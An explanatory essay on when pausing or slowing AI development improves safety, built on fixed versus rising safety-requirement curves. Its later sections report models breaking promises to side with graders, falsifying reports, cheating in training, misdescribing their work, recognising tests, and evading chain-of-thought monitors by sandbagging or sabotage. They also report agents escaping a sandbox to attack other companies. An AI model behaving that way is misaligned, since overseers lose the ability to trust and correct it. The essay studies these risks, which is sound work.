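# When Delaying or Pausing AI Development Improves Safety: Fixed and Rising Safety Requirements

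## What a pause is meant to achieve, and how its value is measured

A pause in AI development is a period in which nobody develops an AI system more capable than the best existing one. Its advocates usually argue that companies are making AI systems more powerful faster than anyone is learning to keep them under control, and that a pause would give safety research time to catch up. In 2022, few people who worried about AI took the idea seriously. By the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help prepare ways to slow AI development.

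It is harder to say whether a pause would make anyone safer. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that extra time is worth having only if safety research uses it to develop protection. Nobody has measured how much protection safety research produces in a given amount of time.

### Pause, slowdown and delay

A slowdown is milder than a pause because development continues, but at less than full speed. Full speed means the path that capability would follow with no restraint. In Gan's model of a leading AI company, the company follows this path when it divides its computing power in the usual way between customers, capability research and safety research, and no regulator interferes.

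The delay from a pause or slowdown is the number of months by which a given level of capability arrives later than it would have at full speed. A twelve-month pause may produce a delay of less than twelve months, because chips, methods and data can accumulate unused in the meantime (a stockpile called an overhang), and companies that use them afterwards will make up some of the lost time.

A pause in this sense leaves existing systems in use but covers models that a company trains and keeps to itself, because halting only public releases would let capabilities keep increasing out of public view. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, lists a temporary pause as the simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) and explicitly includes internal models.

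Much of the debate in 2026 uses the looser word "pacing". The AI Futures Project uses it to mean moderating when AIs above a certain capability appear in a given country or worldwide, which includes both pauses and slowdowns. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses it more narrowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says pacing requires companies to take adequate time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but not to halt model training.

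### The catastrophe at issue

A pause might affect several kinds of harm from AI. The one considered here is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes it as a situation in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. People might cede control by handing over more and more decisions, or AI systems might undermine the measures meant to contain them. Gan's model concerns misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Gan assumes that the danger rises with capability, because a more capable system is both more likely to pursue such goals and better able to escape control.

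The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, says that for the active route an AI system would need a combination of abilities, a tendency to use them against human intentions, and a setting that gave it enough access to do damage. It judged that systems at the time lacked the required combination of abilities, and noted that experts disagree about what level would be enough.

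On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had broken out of a sealed test environment, got onto the internet and attacked the systems of at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The economic damage was minimal, and people regained control. Amodei worries about a group of agents that is equally misaligned but more capable.

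### Capability, safety knowledge and the safety margin

The argument for a pause rests on comparing two quantities. Capability (C) is how powerful the most advanced AI systems are. Safety knowledge (S) is the stock of usable results from research on how to train systems to pursue intended goals, see what happens inside them, and test them. Neither has a natural unit. Gan measures safety knowledge by the protection it gives, so that a fixed addition to the stock halves the monthly risk from a model of a given capability. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) suggests that both quantities could also be measured by their inputs, in dollars or researcher-months.

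The requirement curve (R) connects the two. For each level of capability, it gives the safety knowledge that people need in order to develop and run such AI at an acceptable risk. Subtracting the requirement at the current capability from the knowledge in hand leaves the safety margin:

safety margin = S − R(C)

A negative margin is a shortfall. During a pause, C stays constant, so R(C) does too, and any safety research done in that time improves the margin. How the margin changes once development resumes depends on the shape of the curve.

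Cotton-Barratt illustrates fixed and rising safety requirements with fire protection and computer security. Builders can stop buildings from burning down by using fire-resistant materials, and the same materials work for much larger buildings than anyone first had in mind, so the requirement is fixed once the solution is found. In computer security, the requirement keeps rising because each advance in the underlying infrastructure opens new routes of attack. A pause long enough to close the shortfall in AI safety closes it permanently if the problem resembles fire protection, but if it resembles computer security, the shortfall can reopen as soon as companies start building stronger systems again. Real problems tend to mix the two, and Cotton-Barratt notes that even in computer security a particular vulnerability often has a clean fix.

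People choose what counts as "acceptable risk", and a stricter standard raises the whole curve. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would allow each company about a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. By comparison, the US aviation regulator tolerates at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. A positive margin therefore means that people have met the standard they chose, but some danger may remain.

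Treating capability as a single number is also a simplification that can mislead. In a 2026 essay on restraining AI capabilities, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, writes that narrower or less autonomous systems might deliver many of the benefits of advanced AI without the same fears about control. Policy could then steer development toward such systems, as well as stop and start it.

### Measuring the value of a pause

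From here on, the safety value of a pause means the change it causes in the probability of catastrophe, compared with full speed:

safety value = P(catastrophe at full speed) − P(catastrophe with the pause)

The AI Futures Project gives an example for the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. It supposes that at full speed this period would last a year and a half and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a regime of risk limits could lower that chance to around 40 percent. The safety value of the regime would then be about 35 percentage points. The figures are illustrative, and the group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of the safety problem.

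Both probabilities have to cover the period until AI reaches the same level of capability. If they covered the period until the same date, nearly any pause would look good because it delayed the dangerous developments past that date. They also have to include the risk during the pause, when existing systems are still in use. A pause that added more risk while it lasted than it removed later would have a negative safety value.

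Gan uses the standard formula 1 − e^(−H) to convert monthly hazards into the probability of catastrophe over the whole period. H is the sum of the monthly hazards, each being the chance of catastrophe in that month given that none has happened yet. The sum itself is not the probability, because a catastrophe can happen only once. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. A 75 percent probability corresponds to H of about 1.39.

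The conversion matters when the danger is large. Halving every month's hazard in the full-speed example would lower the probability from 75 percent to 50, not to 37.5. Lowering it to 40 percent would require removing nearly two-thirds of the total hazard.

### What the measure leaves out

The total value of a pause depends on its safety value, the benefits that arrive later or never, and the harm that continues in the meantime. In one of Gan's scenarios, a company first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows the full-speed development path while putting its spare computing power into more safety research. On the least favourable assumption about safety research under which this policy still works, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including all of the value from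 the first two years. Gan does not put the reduction in risk and the loss to customers on a common scale.

The measured value of a pause can depend heavily on whose interests and which benefits are counted. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, brought medicine good enough to hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately had a probability x of killing everyone, launching would still give people more expected years of life than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97 percent. Bostrom does not conclude that the world should rush, since waiting a while for a safer launch may be better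 still.

Carlsmith regards leaving out future generations as a glaring moral omission, and views delay more favorably. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. A ten-year pause that lowered the probability of catastrophe from 20 percent to 19.5 would have a positive safety value but would not be worthwhile by this standard, which requires a reduction of at least 1 percentage point over ten years.

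Calculation can't settle how much weight future people deserve. But on either view, anyone working out the total value first needs to know how much the pause lowers the risk, which the safety value measures on its own.

### What earlier proposals wanted the time for

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people worried about extinction from AI had dismissed the obvious response of building it more slowly. Grace used "slowing down" to mean reducing the general speed of progress, moving effort from riskier work to safer work, or halting some kinds of work until there was strong confidence in their safety. She allowed that huge efforts might gain only a couple of years, but safety research and policy work would continue during that time, and international relations and public opinion might shift enough to gain more. Grace was tentative about acting in the near term.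 She thought some counter-arguments could go either way, including that safety research may work better alongside more advanced AI, which would make it wiser to save the slowing for later.

Three months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors were to check compliance. Developers were also to work with policymakers on new regulators, the tracking of large computing facilities, liability rules and public funding for safety research. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute conceded that all this would take longer than six months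 and hoped that the pause would help create the political will for it, but no such pause followed.

Amodei now says that the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With today's models, Amodei believes, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair objection to a pause for alignment research, but it is weaker against what the 2023 letter mostly asked for, since setting up auditors and regulators does not require capable models to study.

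The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. One stored version lists 1,171 signatories who work at frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, gave the number as 1,324 a few days after publication. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capability could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They write that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, build up security and improve oversight.

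The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but they do not ask for a pause. They want international support because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI endorsed the aim but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter does not specify when to use the tools, for how long, or how much the added time would improve safety.

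### The questions to answer

To judge a particular pause, one has to work through four questions, in this order:

1. Which requirement curve applies? If the requirement is fixed, safety research has a finish line and a pause can carry it there. If the requirement rises, what matters is whether safety knowledge can keep pace after development resumes.
2. What continues during the pause? Capability progress may build up unused and return in a rush. Safety research may slow down if researchers have no newer models to study.
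3. What does waiting cost? Existing systems stay in use and carry some risk every month, other dangers persist, and the benefits of better AI come later.
4. When should restraint begin, how long should it last, and should development stop or only slow down? Carlsmith cautions against picturing one great pause after which the race resumes as before, and prefers restraint that applies afresh at each new level of capability, with a realistic way to earn permission for the next.

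## Choosing a requirement curve and working out the delay it calls for

Cotton-Barratt wrote *Safety tax functions* to reconcile two ways of talking about AI safety. Some people talk about finding a solution, after which the work is mostly over. Others talk about a safety tax, meaning that developers must keep spending on safety for as long as they keep spending on capability. If the tax can vary with capability, both groups are describing a curve of the tax against capability, but with different shapes.

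Cotton-Barratt calls problems with a fixed requirement "once-and-done" and problems with a rising requirement "ongoing". Error-correcting codes are a mixed case. They solved the problem of sending data over noisy channels by adding redundant bits that let the receiver repair mistakes. Engineers don't have to solve the problem again for each new channel, but the redundant bits make every message slightly longer.

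### The safety tax

The safety tax at a given level of capability is the total safety investment that level requires, divided by the total capability investment needed to reach it. If the tax never exceeds 10 percent, developers who consistently spend a tenth as much on safety as on capability will stay safe. Under a fixed requirement, the tax falls as capability grows, because the required safety investment stays the same while capability investment increases. The tax stays constant if the requirement rises in proportion to capability investment, and grows if the requirement rises more steeply.

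In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) expects the safety tax on a dangerous technology typically to peak and then settle at a lower long-run level. A weak technology needs little safety work. A mature one has no important general discoveries left to make, so its safety work consists only of applying what people already know. In between, safety also requires research. The tax could have several peaks, or never rise above its long-run level if researchers finish the safety research early. For AI, Cotton-Barratt tentatively places the peak at mildly to moderately superintelligent systems.

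The height of the peak probably matters most for whether developers can coordinate to bear the tax. They could easily accept a tax of 0.1 percent, but spending a thousand times as much on safety as on capability would take extraordinary coordination. A sudden peak is harder to handle than a gradual one because almost all additional work may have to go into safety just after a large jump in capability. People may tolerate a short peak as a one-off burden. The long-run level of the tax matters because competition can gradually weaken any agreement that must last indefinitely.

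A pause is an extreme way to pay a high safety tax. Safety investment continues while capability investment stops, so the ratio of total safety investment to total capability investment rises. But the tax also includes the cost of running AI safely after the research is done, which nobody can pay in advance. Gooen (2026) suggests in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that developers could keep this cost down by reserving expensive, very safe AI agents for the less than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If so, researchers might also need less time, because they could settle for a safety method too expensive for everyday use.

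### A curve for each level of risk

Cotton-Barratt compares the curves for different levels of acceptable risk to the contours on a map. When people understand a problem well and extra safety mostly means adding backups, the contours lie close together, so meeting a much stricter standard takes only a little more work. When people have little idea how hard the problem is, as may be true of AI safety, the contours are far apart. The contours may move closer together as researchers make progress, but only if they can tell whether their solutions work.

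The contours take an exact form in Gan's model, where the required knowledge is the logarithm of the factor by which research must reduce the monthly hazard:

R(C) = ln(h(C) / c)

Here h(C) is the monthly hazard from using AI of capability C, before any safety research reduces it, and c is the monthly hazard people will accept. In Gan's main scenario, the most capable model has a hazard about 57 times the accepted limit, so R is about 4.05, or 5.8 halvings of the hazard. Cutting the limit in half adds one halving to the requirement at every level of capability. If a company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at Gan's standard rate of learning, so a limit ten times stricter would add nearly ten months of research. Gan derives that rate from the AI Futures Project's illustrative risk figures.

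### Why "linear" and "convex" depend on the units

A linear requirement rises in proportion to capability, and a convex one rises more and more steeply. But the same requirement can be linear on one scale of capability and convex on another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of capability. It set the index's arbitrary scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose linearly, by 14 points a year, after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

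METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. By that conversion, the steady 14 points a year is a sevenfold annual increase in time horizon.

If each doubling of the time horizon requires the same amount of additional safety knowledge, the requirement is a straight line on Epoch AI's index but flattens out when plotted against the time horizon. If the requirement is instead proportional to the time horizon, it rises exponentially on the index. The units of safety knowledge also affect the curve's shape. A requirement that rises by one halving of the hazard at each step is linear on Gan's scale, but it doubles at each step if safety is measured by the factor of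 hazard reduction.

Measuring both quantities by investment doesn't fix the curve's shape permanently, because AI changes how much a given investment achieves. Cotton-Barratt notes that if AI automates capability research faster than safety research, the necessary tax rises. The tax could rise even if the systems were no harder to make safe.

However, changing the units does not change the delay. The delay for any AI system depends on when developers would build it at full speed and when safety researchers will know enough to make it acceptably safe. So the useful comparison is between how much the requirement rises over a year of full-speed progress and how much safety researchers learn in that year.

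### Three curves that agree at first

The following numbers are an illustration and have no measurements behind them. At full speed, capability rises by 2 levels a year and safety knowledge by 10 units a year, both from zero. AI below level 10 is too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the requirement starts to matter at level 10. Three people agree that level 10 requires 70 units of safety knowledge, but they believe in different curves:

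- Fixed: R = 70
- Linear: R = 7C
- Convex: R = 0.7C²

At full speed, developers reach level 10 in year 5, when researchers have 50 units. Researchers need two more years to learn the missing 20, so all three people would delay level 10 until year 7. More generally, researchers need R(C)/10 years to learn enough for level C, and developers need C/2 years to reach it at full speed:

delay required at level C = R(C)/10 − C/2

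A negative result means that the level requires no delay of its own. Developers who waited earlier still reach it late, because they cannot go faster than full speed to make up the time. The total delay is therefore the largest that any dangerous level has required so far.

| Capability level | Reached at full speed | Knowledge by then | Fixed: requirement and total delay | Linear: requirement and total delay | Convex: requirement and total delay |
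|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Year 5 | 50 units | 70 units, 2 years | 70 units, 2 years | 70 units, 2 years |
| 12 | Year 6 | 60 units | 70 units, 2 years | 84 units, 2.4 years | 100.8 units, 4.1 years |
| 15 | Year 7.5 | 75 units | 70 units, 2 years | 105 units, 3 years | 157.5 units, 8.25 years |
| 20 | Year 10 | 100 units | 70 units, 2 years | 140 units, 4 years | 280 units, 18 years |

At level 20, the linear curve gives a total delay of 140/10 − 10 = 4 years, and the convex curve gives 280/10 − 10 = 18 years. The fixed curve gives 70/10 − 10 = −3, so the total stays at the 2 years developers already waited for level 10.

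If developers paused for two years just before level 10 and then returned to full speed, they would reach level 20 in year 12, when researchers would have 120 units. That is 50 more than the fixed curve requires, but 20 fewer than the linear curve requires and 160 fewer than the convex curve requires.

The three people could all sign an agreement for a two-year pause without settling their disagreement, but they could not all agree to return to full speed afterwards. Averaging their delays would not help either, because the average for level 20 is 8 years, which is four times as long as needed if the requirement is fixed and 10 years too short if it is convex.

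One pause can be enough even if the requirement keeps rising slowly. Full-speed development brings 5 units of safety knowledge with each level of capability. If the requirement rises by less than 5 units per level after level 10, ordinary safety research can keep up, and the first two years of delay are enough. Many of Cotton-Barratt's mixed cases, in which people solve the main problem and a small continuing requirement remains, would work this way. If the requirement instead climbed steeply along the convex curve to level 15 and then stopped rising, the total delay would be 8.25 years, and no further delay would be needed.

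Small errors in the requirement can cause large errors in the delay, because the delay is the difference between two much longer periods. Raising the requirement at level 10 by 10 percent, from 70 units to 77, lengthens the delay by 35 percent, from 2 years to 2.7. The delay is just as sensitive to the speed of safety research. If researchers learned 14 units a year instead of 10, the fixed and linear curves would require no delay, while the convex curve would still require 10 years by level 20.

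Gan does a similar calculation for the takeoff period. With all computing power in safety research, knowledge grows by 0.236 a month, so the 4.05 needed for the most capable model takes at least 17.2 months. Gan's scenario allows 30 months for the whole period, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less than about 57 percent as productive as Gan's standard assumption, researchers cannot learn enough in 30 months under any policy. The true minimum is higher, since a company that puts all its computing power into safety has none left to develop the model.

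The delays in the table depend on two favourable assumptions: researchers keep learning at their usual speed during a pause, and developers build up no overhang.

### When nobody knows the requirement

Someone who knew the requirement was fixed at 70 units would see no safety benefit in a one-year pause, because researchers would have only 60 units when it ended. People who don't know the requirement have to use probabilities.

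The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) gives a simple model for one-off problems whose difficulty people cannot estimate even to within a factor of ten. Each problem has a threshold: people solve it completely once they have put in that much work, and not at all before. Without a good idea of the threshold, they can treat it as "log-uniform" between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y, which means that it is as likely to lie between 10 and 20 as between 100 and 200. The chance that z units of work are enough is then:

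chance of success = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose that the fixed requirement in the illustration is log-uniformly distributed between 10 and 1,000 units. At full speed, researchers have 50 units and a log(5)/log(100), or about 35 percent, chance of meeting the requirement. A two-year pause brings them to 70 units and raises the chance to log(7)/log(100), or about 42 percent. If a shortfall always led to catastrophe and meeting the requirement always prevented one, the pause would have a safety value of about 7 percentage points.

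The first year of the pause adds about 4 points and the second about 3, so even a one-year pause has some value. The gain per year shrinks because each doubling of total units adds 15 points but takes longer than the last. A five-year pause would give researchers 100 units and a 50 percent chance, and a ten-year pause would give them 150 units and a 59 percent chance.

These gains depend on the range. The Global Priorities Project suggests that people are ignorant of a problem's difficulty only if they put no more than 30 percent of the probability within any factor of ten. A range from 10 to 1,000 puts 50 percent in each factor of ten, so it reflects more knowledge than that. With a range from 10 to 100,000, the two-year pause would raise the chance of success only from about 17 percent to 21 percent. The model also assumes that the problem has a solution. If it might not, the gain is the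 model's figure multiplied by the probability that a solution exists.

If researchers can recognise success, they will know in year 5 whether 50 units were enough. If they have not succeeded, they can rule out every threshold up to 50, and the chance that the next 20 units are enough is log(70/50)/log(1000/50), or about 11 percent. This is higher than 7 percent because it excludes the cases in which 50 units were enough and no pause was needed. They could also end the pause as soon as they succeeded. If they can't tell a real solution from one that only looks good, they have to choose the length of the pause in advance, and may stop too early or pause longer than necessary.

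Failure is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the problem is hard or that the approach was bad. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this ambiguity with someone who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides limited effort among them. A disappointing first year of a pause would therefore be weak evidence that a second year would be wasted, especially if researchers had tried only a few approaches.

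People sometimes know enough about a problem to estimate the work it needs more accurately than the log-uniform model does. If a routine part of the safety work, such as building and checking a set of tests, were certain to take 80 units, a two-year pause would end before anyone could succeed. If researchers knew a slow but reliable method that took 150 units, a ten-year pause would guarantee success, whereas the log-uniform model puts the chance at 59 percent.

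### When several problems must all be solved

In October 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill and Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, debated the value of extra time for problems other than AI takeover, such as concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. The debate took place in the comments on MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025). MacAskill argued that the returns to extra time diminish at least as strongly as the log-uniform model implies, so stretching a period of very rapid AI progress from six months to a year is worth at least as much as stretching it from one decade to two. He also considered the shorter extension much easier to achieve. He thought the early gains were probably even larger, partly because short pauses would keep people from being taken by surprise.

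Dai replied that returns may increase at first if people have to solve several problems and failing at any one of them would lose most of the value of the future. Suppose that the chance of solving one problem after a pause of x years is:

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

The chance is 50 percent with no pause, and every ten years cuts the remaining chance of failure in half. If there are four such problems, equally hard and independent of one another, the chance of solving all of them is f(x) multiplied by itself four times, or f(x)⁴. Dai gave only the two formulas and did not specify a unit for x. Reading x as years gives these values:

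| Length of pause | One problem: f | Gain over previous ten years | Four problems: f⁴ | Gain over previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | – | 6% | – |
| 10 years | 75% | 25 points | 32% | 25 points |
| 20 years | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 59% | 27 points |
| 30 years | 94% | 6 points | 77% | 19 points |
| 40 years | 97% | 3 points | 88% | 11 points |

With one problem, the first year of the pause is the most valuable. With four problems, a year is worth about 1.7 points at the start and rises to 2.9 by year 10 before its value starts to fall. The early years are worth less because solving one problem achieves little while the other three are likely to remain unsolved.

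The effect is stronger in the running illustration. If four independent problems each have an unknown requirement between 10 and 1,000 units, and researchers gain 10 units a year on all of them, the chance of solving all four by year 5 is about 1.5 percent. A two-year pause raises it to 3.2 percent, a gain of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 7 for a single problem. Each further year of pause adds more to this chance than the one before, until the pause has lasted about 15 years.

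Dai gave two other reasons why long pauses might be worth disproportionately more. People might develop ways to enhance human intelligence, and each new generation could then speed up the work. Humanity might also come to understand the situation well enough to choose a good policy on AI, which would make the last period before that point extremely valuable. Both reasons apply mainly to pauses lasting decades.

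The case for increasing returns is strongest when the problems are separate. If a single insight would solve all four, the chance of success is f, and the early years are again the most valuable. But if the problems are separate and the same researchers must divide their time among them, progress on each is a quarter as fast. In Dai's example, the first ten years would then raise the chance of solving all four from about 6 percent to 11 percent, rather than to 32 percent, and returns would keep increasing for 40 years instead of 10.

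## Evidence on how the required safety effort grows with capability

How long a delay needs to be for safety depends heavily on the requirement curve, which nobody has measured. To measure it directly, researchers would set a safety standard, take a series of increasingly capable models, and record how much new safety knowledge was needed for each one to meet the standard. If the requirement is fixed, then after some point existing methods would work on all later models, and developers would only have to apply them. If it is rising, each new model would need more research, and the amounts would show how steep the curve is.

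Developers can't run this experiment yet, because they have no reliable way to measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe and no common unit for safety work. They can also study only existing models. In the running illustration, the three curves separate only above level 10, where AI first becomes dangerous. Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model. If that is right, today's evidence comes from models below the range where the curves differ.

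Researchers have instead measured parts of the problem: how strongly training pushes models toward unwanted behaviour, how well weaker supervisors can check stronger models, how often models detect that they are being tested, and how much misbehaviour remains after safety training.

### Whether training makes models side with the grader

AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that seeks high scores from the grader does as well as one that does what its developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) called seeking high scores "reward-seeking" and tested whether it grew during training.

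The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. They generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one thing and another authority preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy does what the grader prefers in its own documents, the model is following the grader over the other authority.

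The preferences at first concerned trivial points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The team used three style choices and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Testing each style choice with every pair of authorities in both directions required 36 copies of each version, which the team ran on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities. Results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little during training, so the later versions were not simply more responsive to whatever they had read.

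The team then tested the model on a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The late version broke its promise in 87 percent of trials after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9 percent after training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The grader's supposed preference therefore changed the rate of broken promises by 16 percentage points in the early version and 78 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

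These results concern the danger that exists before any safety work, and they suggest that the required safety effort rises with capability. Reward-seeking could also make safety training less effective, because a model might learn only what graders want and behave well only where it expects grading. But the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the trend was weaker on some of them. The trend was also measured against the amount of training, not capability itself. A developer might reach the same capability in a different way, or remove the reward-seeking afterwards with little effort.

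Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, reports a different pattern in Mythos 5.1. After Anthropic adjusted for task type and length, the share of episodes in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a grader stayed roughly constant through reinforcement learning. However, the share was high from the start, and a model can reason about a grader without siding with it.

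### How well weaker supervisors can check stronger models

People cannot check everything a highly capable model does, so many safety plans rely on weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) models this supervision as a game and rates both sides on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91 percent. At a 400-point gap, the paper estimates that oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in a debate, 13.5 percent in the hidden-role game Mafia, 10 percent in a game about backdoors in code, and 9.4 percent in a war game. The rates fall further for stronger systems. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a paper on detecting deception in negotiations between AI models, cites earlier experiments in which deception by the stronger model increased as the gap in capability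 grew.

Both results support a rising safety requirement if the supervisors stay the same. But if developers can always build a trusted supervisor only slightly weaker than the newest model, the gap between the two need not widen as capability rises. The supervision method also matters a great deal, since debate cancelled most of the stronger side's advantage and the war game cancelled almost none.

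Anthropic ran into a similar gap while training Mythos 5.1. Some tasks in which the model operated a computer rewarded cheating, such as guessing the password at a login screen. Anthropic had checked these tasks with older models, which were not capable enough to find some of the tricks. A later audit flagged about half of the company's computer-use environments. Anthropic then found that weaker models could catch more of the tricks if they had much more computing power and suitable instructions. The safety requirement rose, but developers could meet part of it by using more computing power with a method they already had.

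Developers also supervise models by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra controls this text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and puts less incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI had not seen it hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

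Anthropic said in September 2026 that improving monitoring and reducing cheating in reinforcement learning become harder as models advance. This is the most direct statement by a developer in support of a rising safety requirement. However, it is a judgement without figures, and Anthropic made it while explaining why it supports pacing.

### Whether more capable models recognise tests

Even if a more capable model is no more dangerous than the last, researchers may need to know more to confirm that it is safe. A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only during the test.

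Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to count the audit transcripts in which awareness of a test appears to shape a real choice. They made up 32 percent of transcripts for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collected these figures and objected that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour.

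The company had made such an estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. When it suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompt instructions. Other results changed little. Mowshowitz quoted this finding in *Claude Opus 4.6* and agreed that test awareness was not yet distorting the evaluations much.

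Studies of openly available models disagree about whether test awareness rises steadily with size. Chaudhary and colleagues (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, 2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and argued that awareness follows a power law, a regular mathematical relationship with size. Manek (*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, 2026) tested more sizes within some model families and found no such regular pattern.

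Manek measured how well a simple probe of a model's internal activity distinguished tests from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the score rose from 0.71 for the smallest model to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, then fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In the Gemma 2 family, it fell from 0.76 to 0.59 as size increased. The Claude figures are more relevant to advanced AI because they come from models near the frontier, but they cover only four releases in four months.

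### Misbehaviour in successive models

The main evidence for a flat or falling safety requirement is that newer models often misbehave less than older ones. Anthropic screened training episodes from every model it had released since Claude Opus 4.6. On the same set of tasks, Opus 4.6 clearly misdescribed its own work in 0.59 percent of episodes and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.18 percent. On a large family of coding tasks, the earlier models were rewarded for cheating in 0.12 to 0.44 percent of episodes, compared with about 0.06 percent for Mythos 5.1.

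In an OpenAI simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. More capable models do not always behave worse than others from the same period, either. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was less aligned than the company's more capable recent models.

These results support the optimistic view that alignment is proving tractable. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to work at every stage of training, from choosing the initial data to grading in reinforcement learning. It treats alignment as the main way to prevent misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. If ordinary engineering keeps producing gains like these, safety knowledge may be growing at least as fast as the safety requirement.

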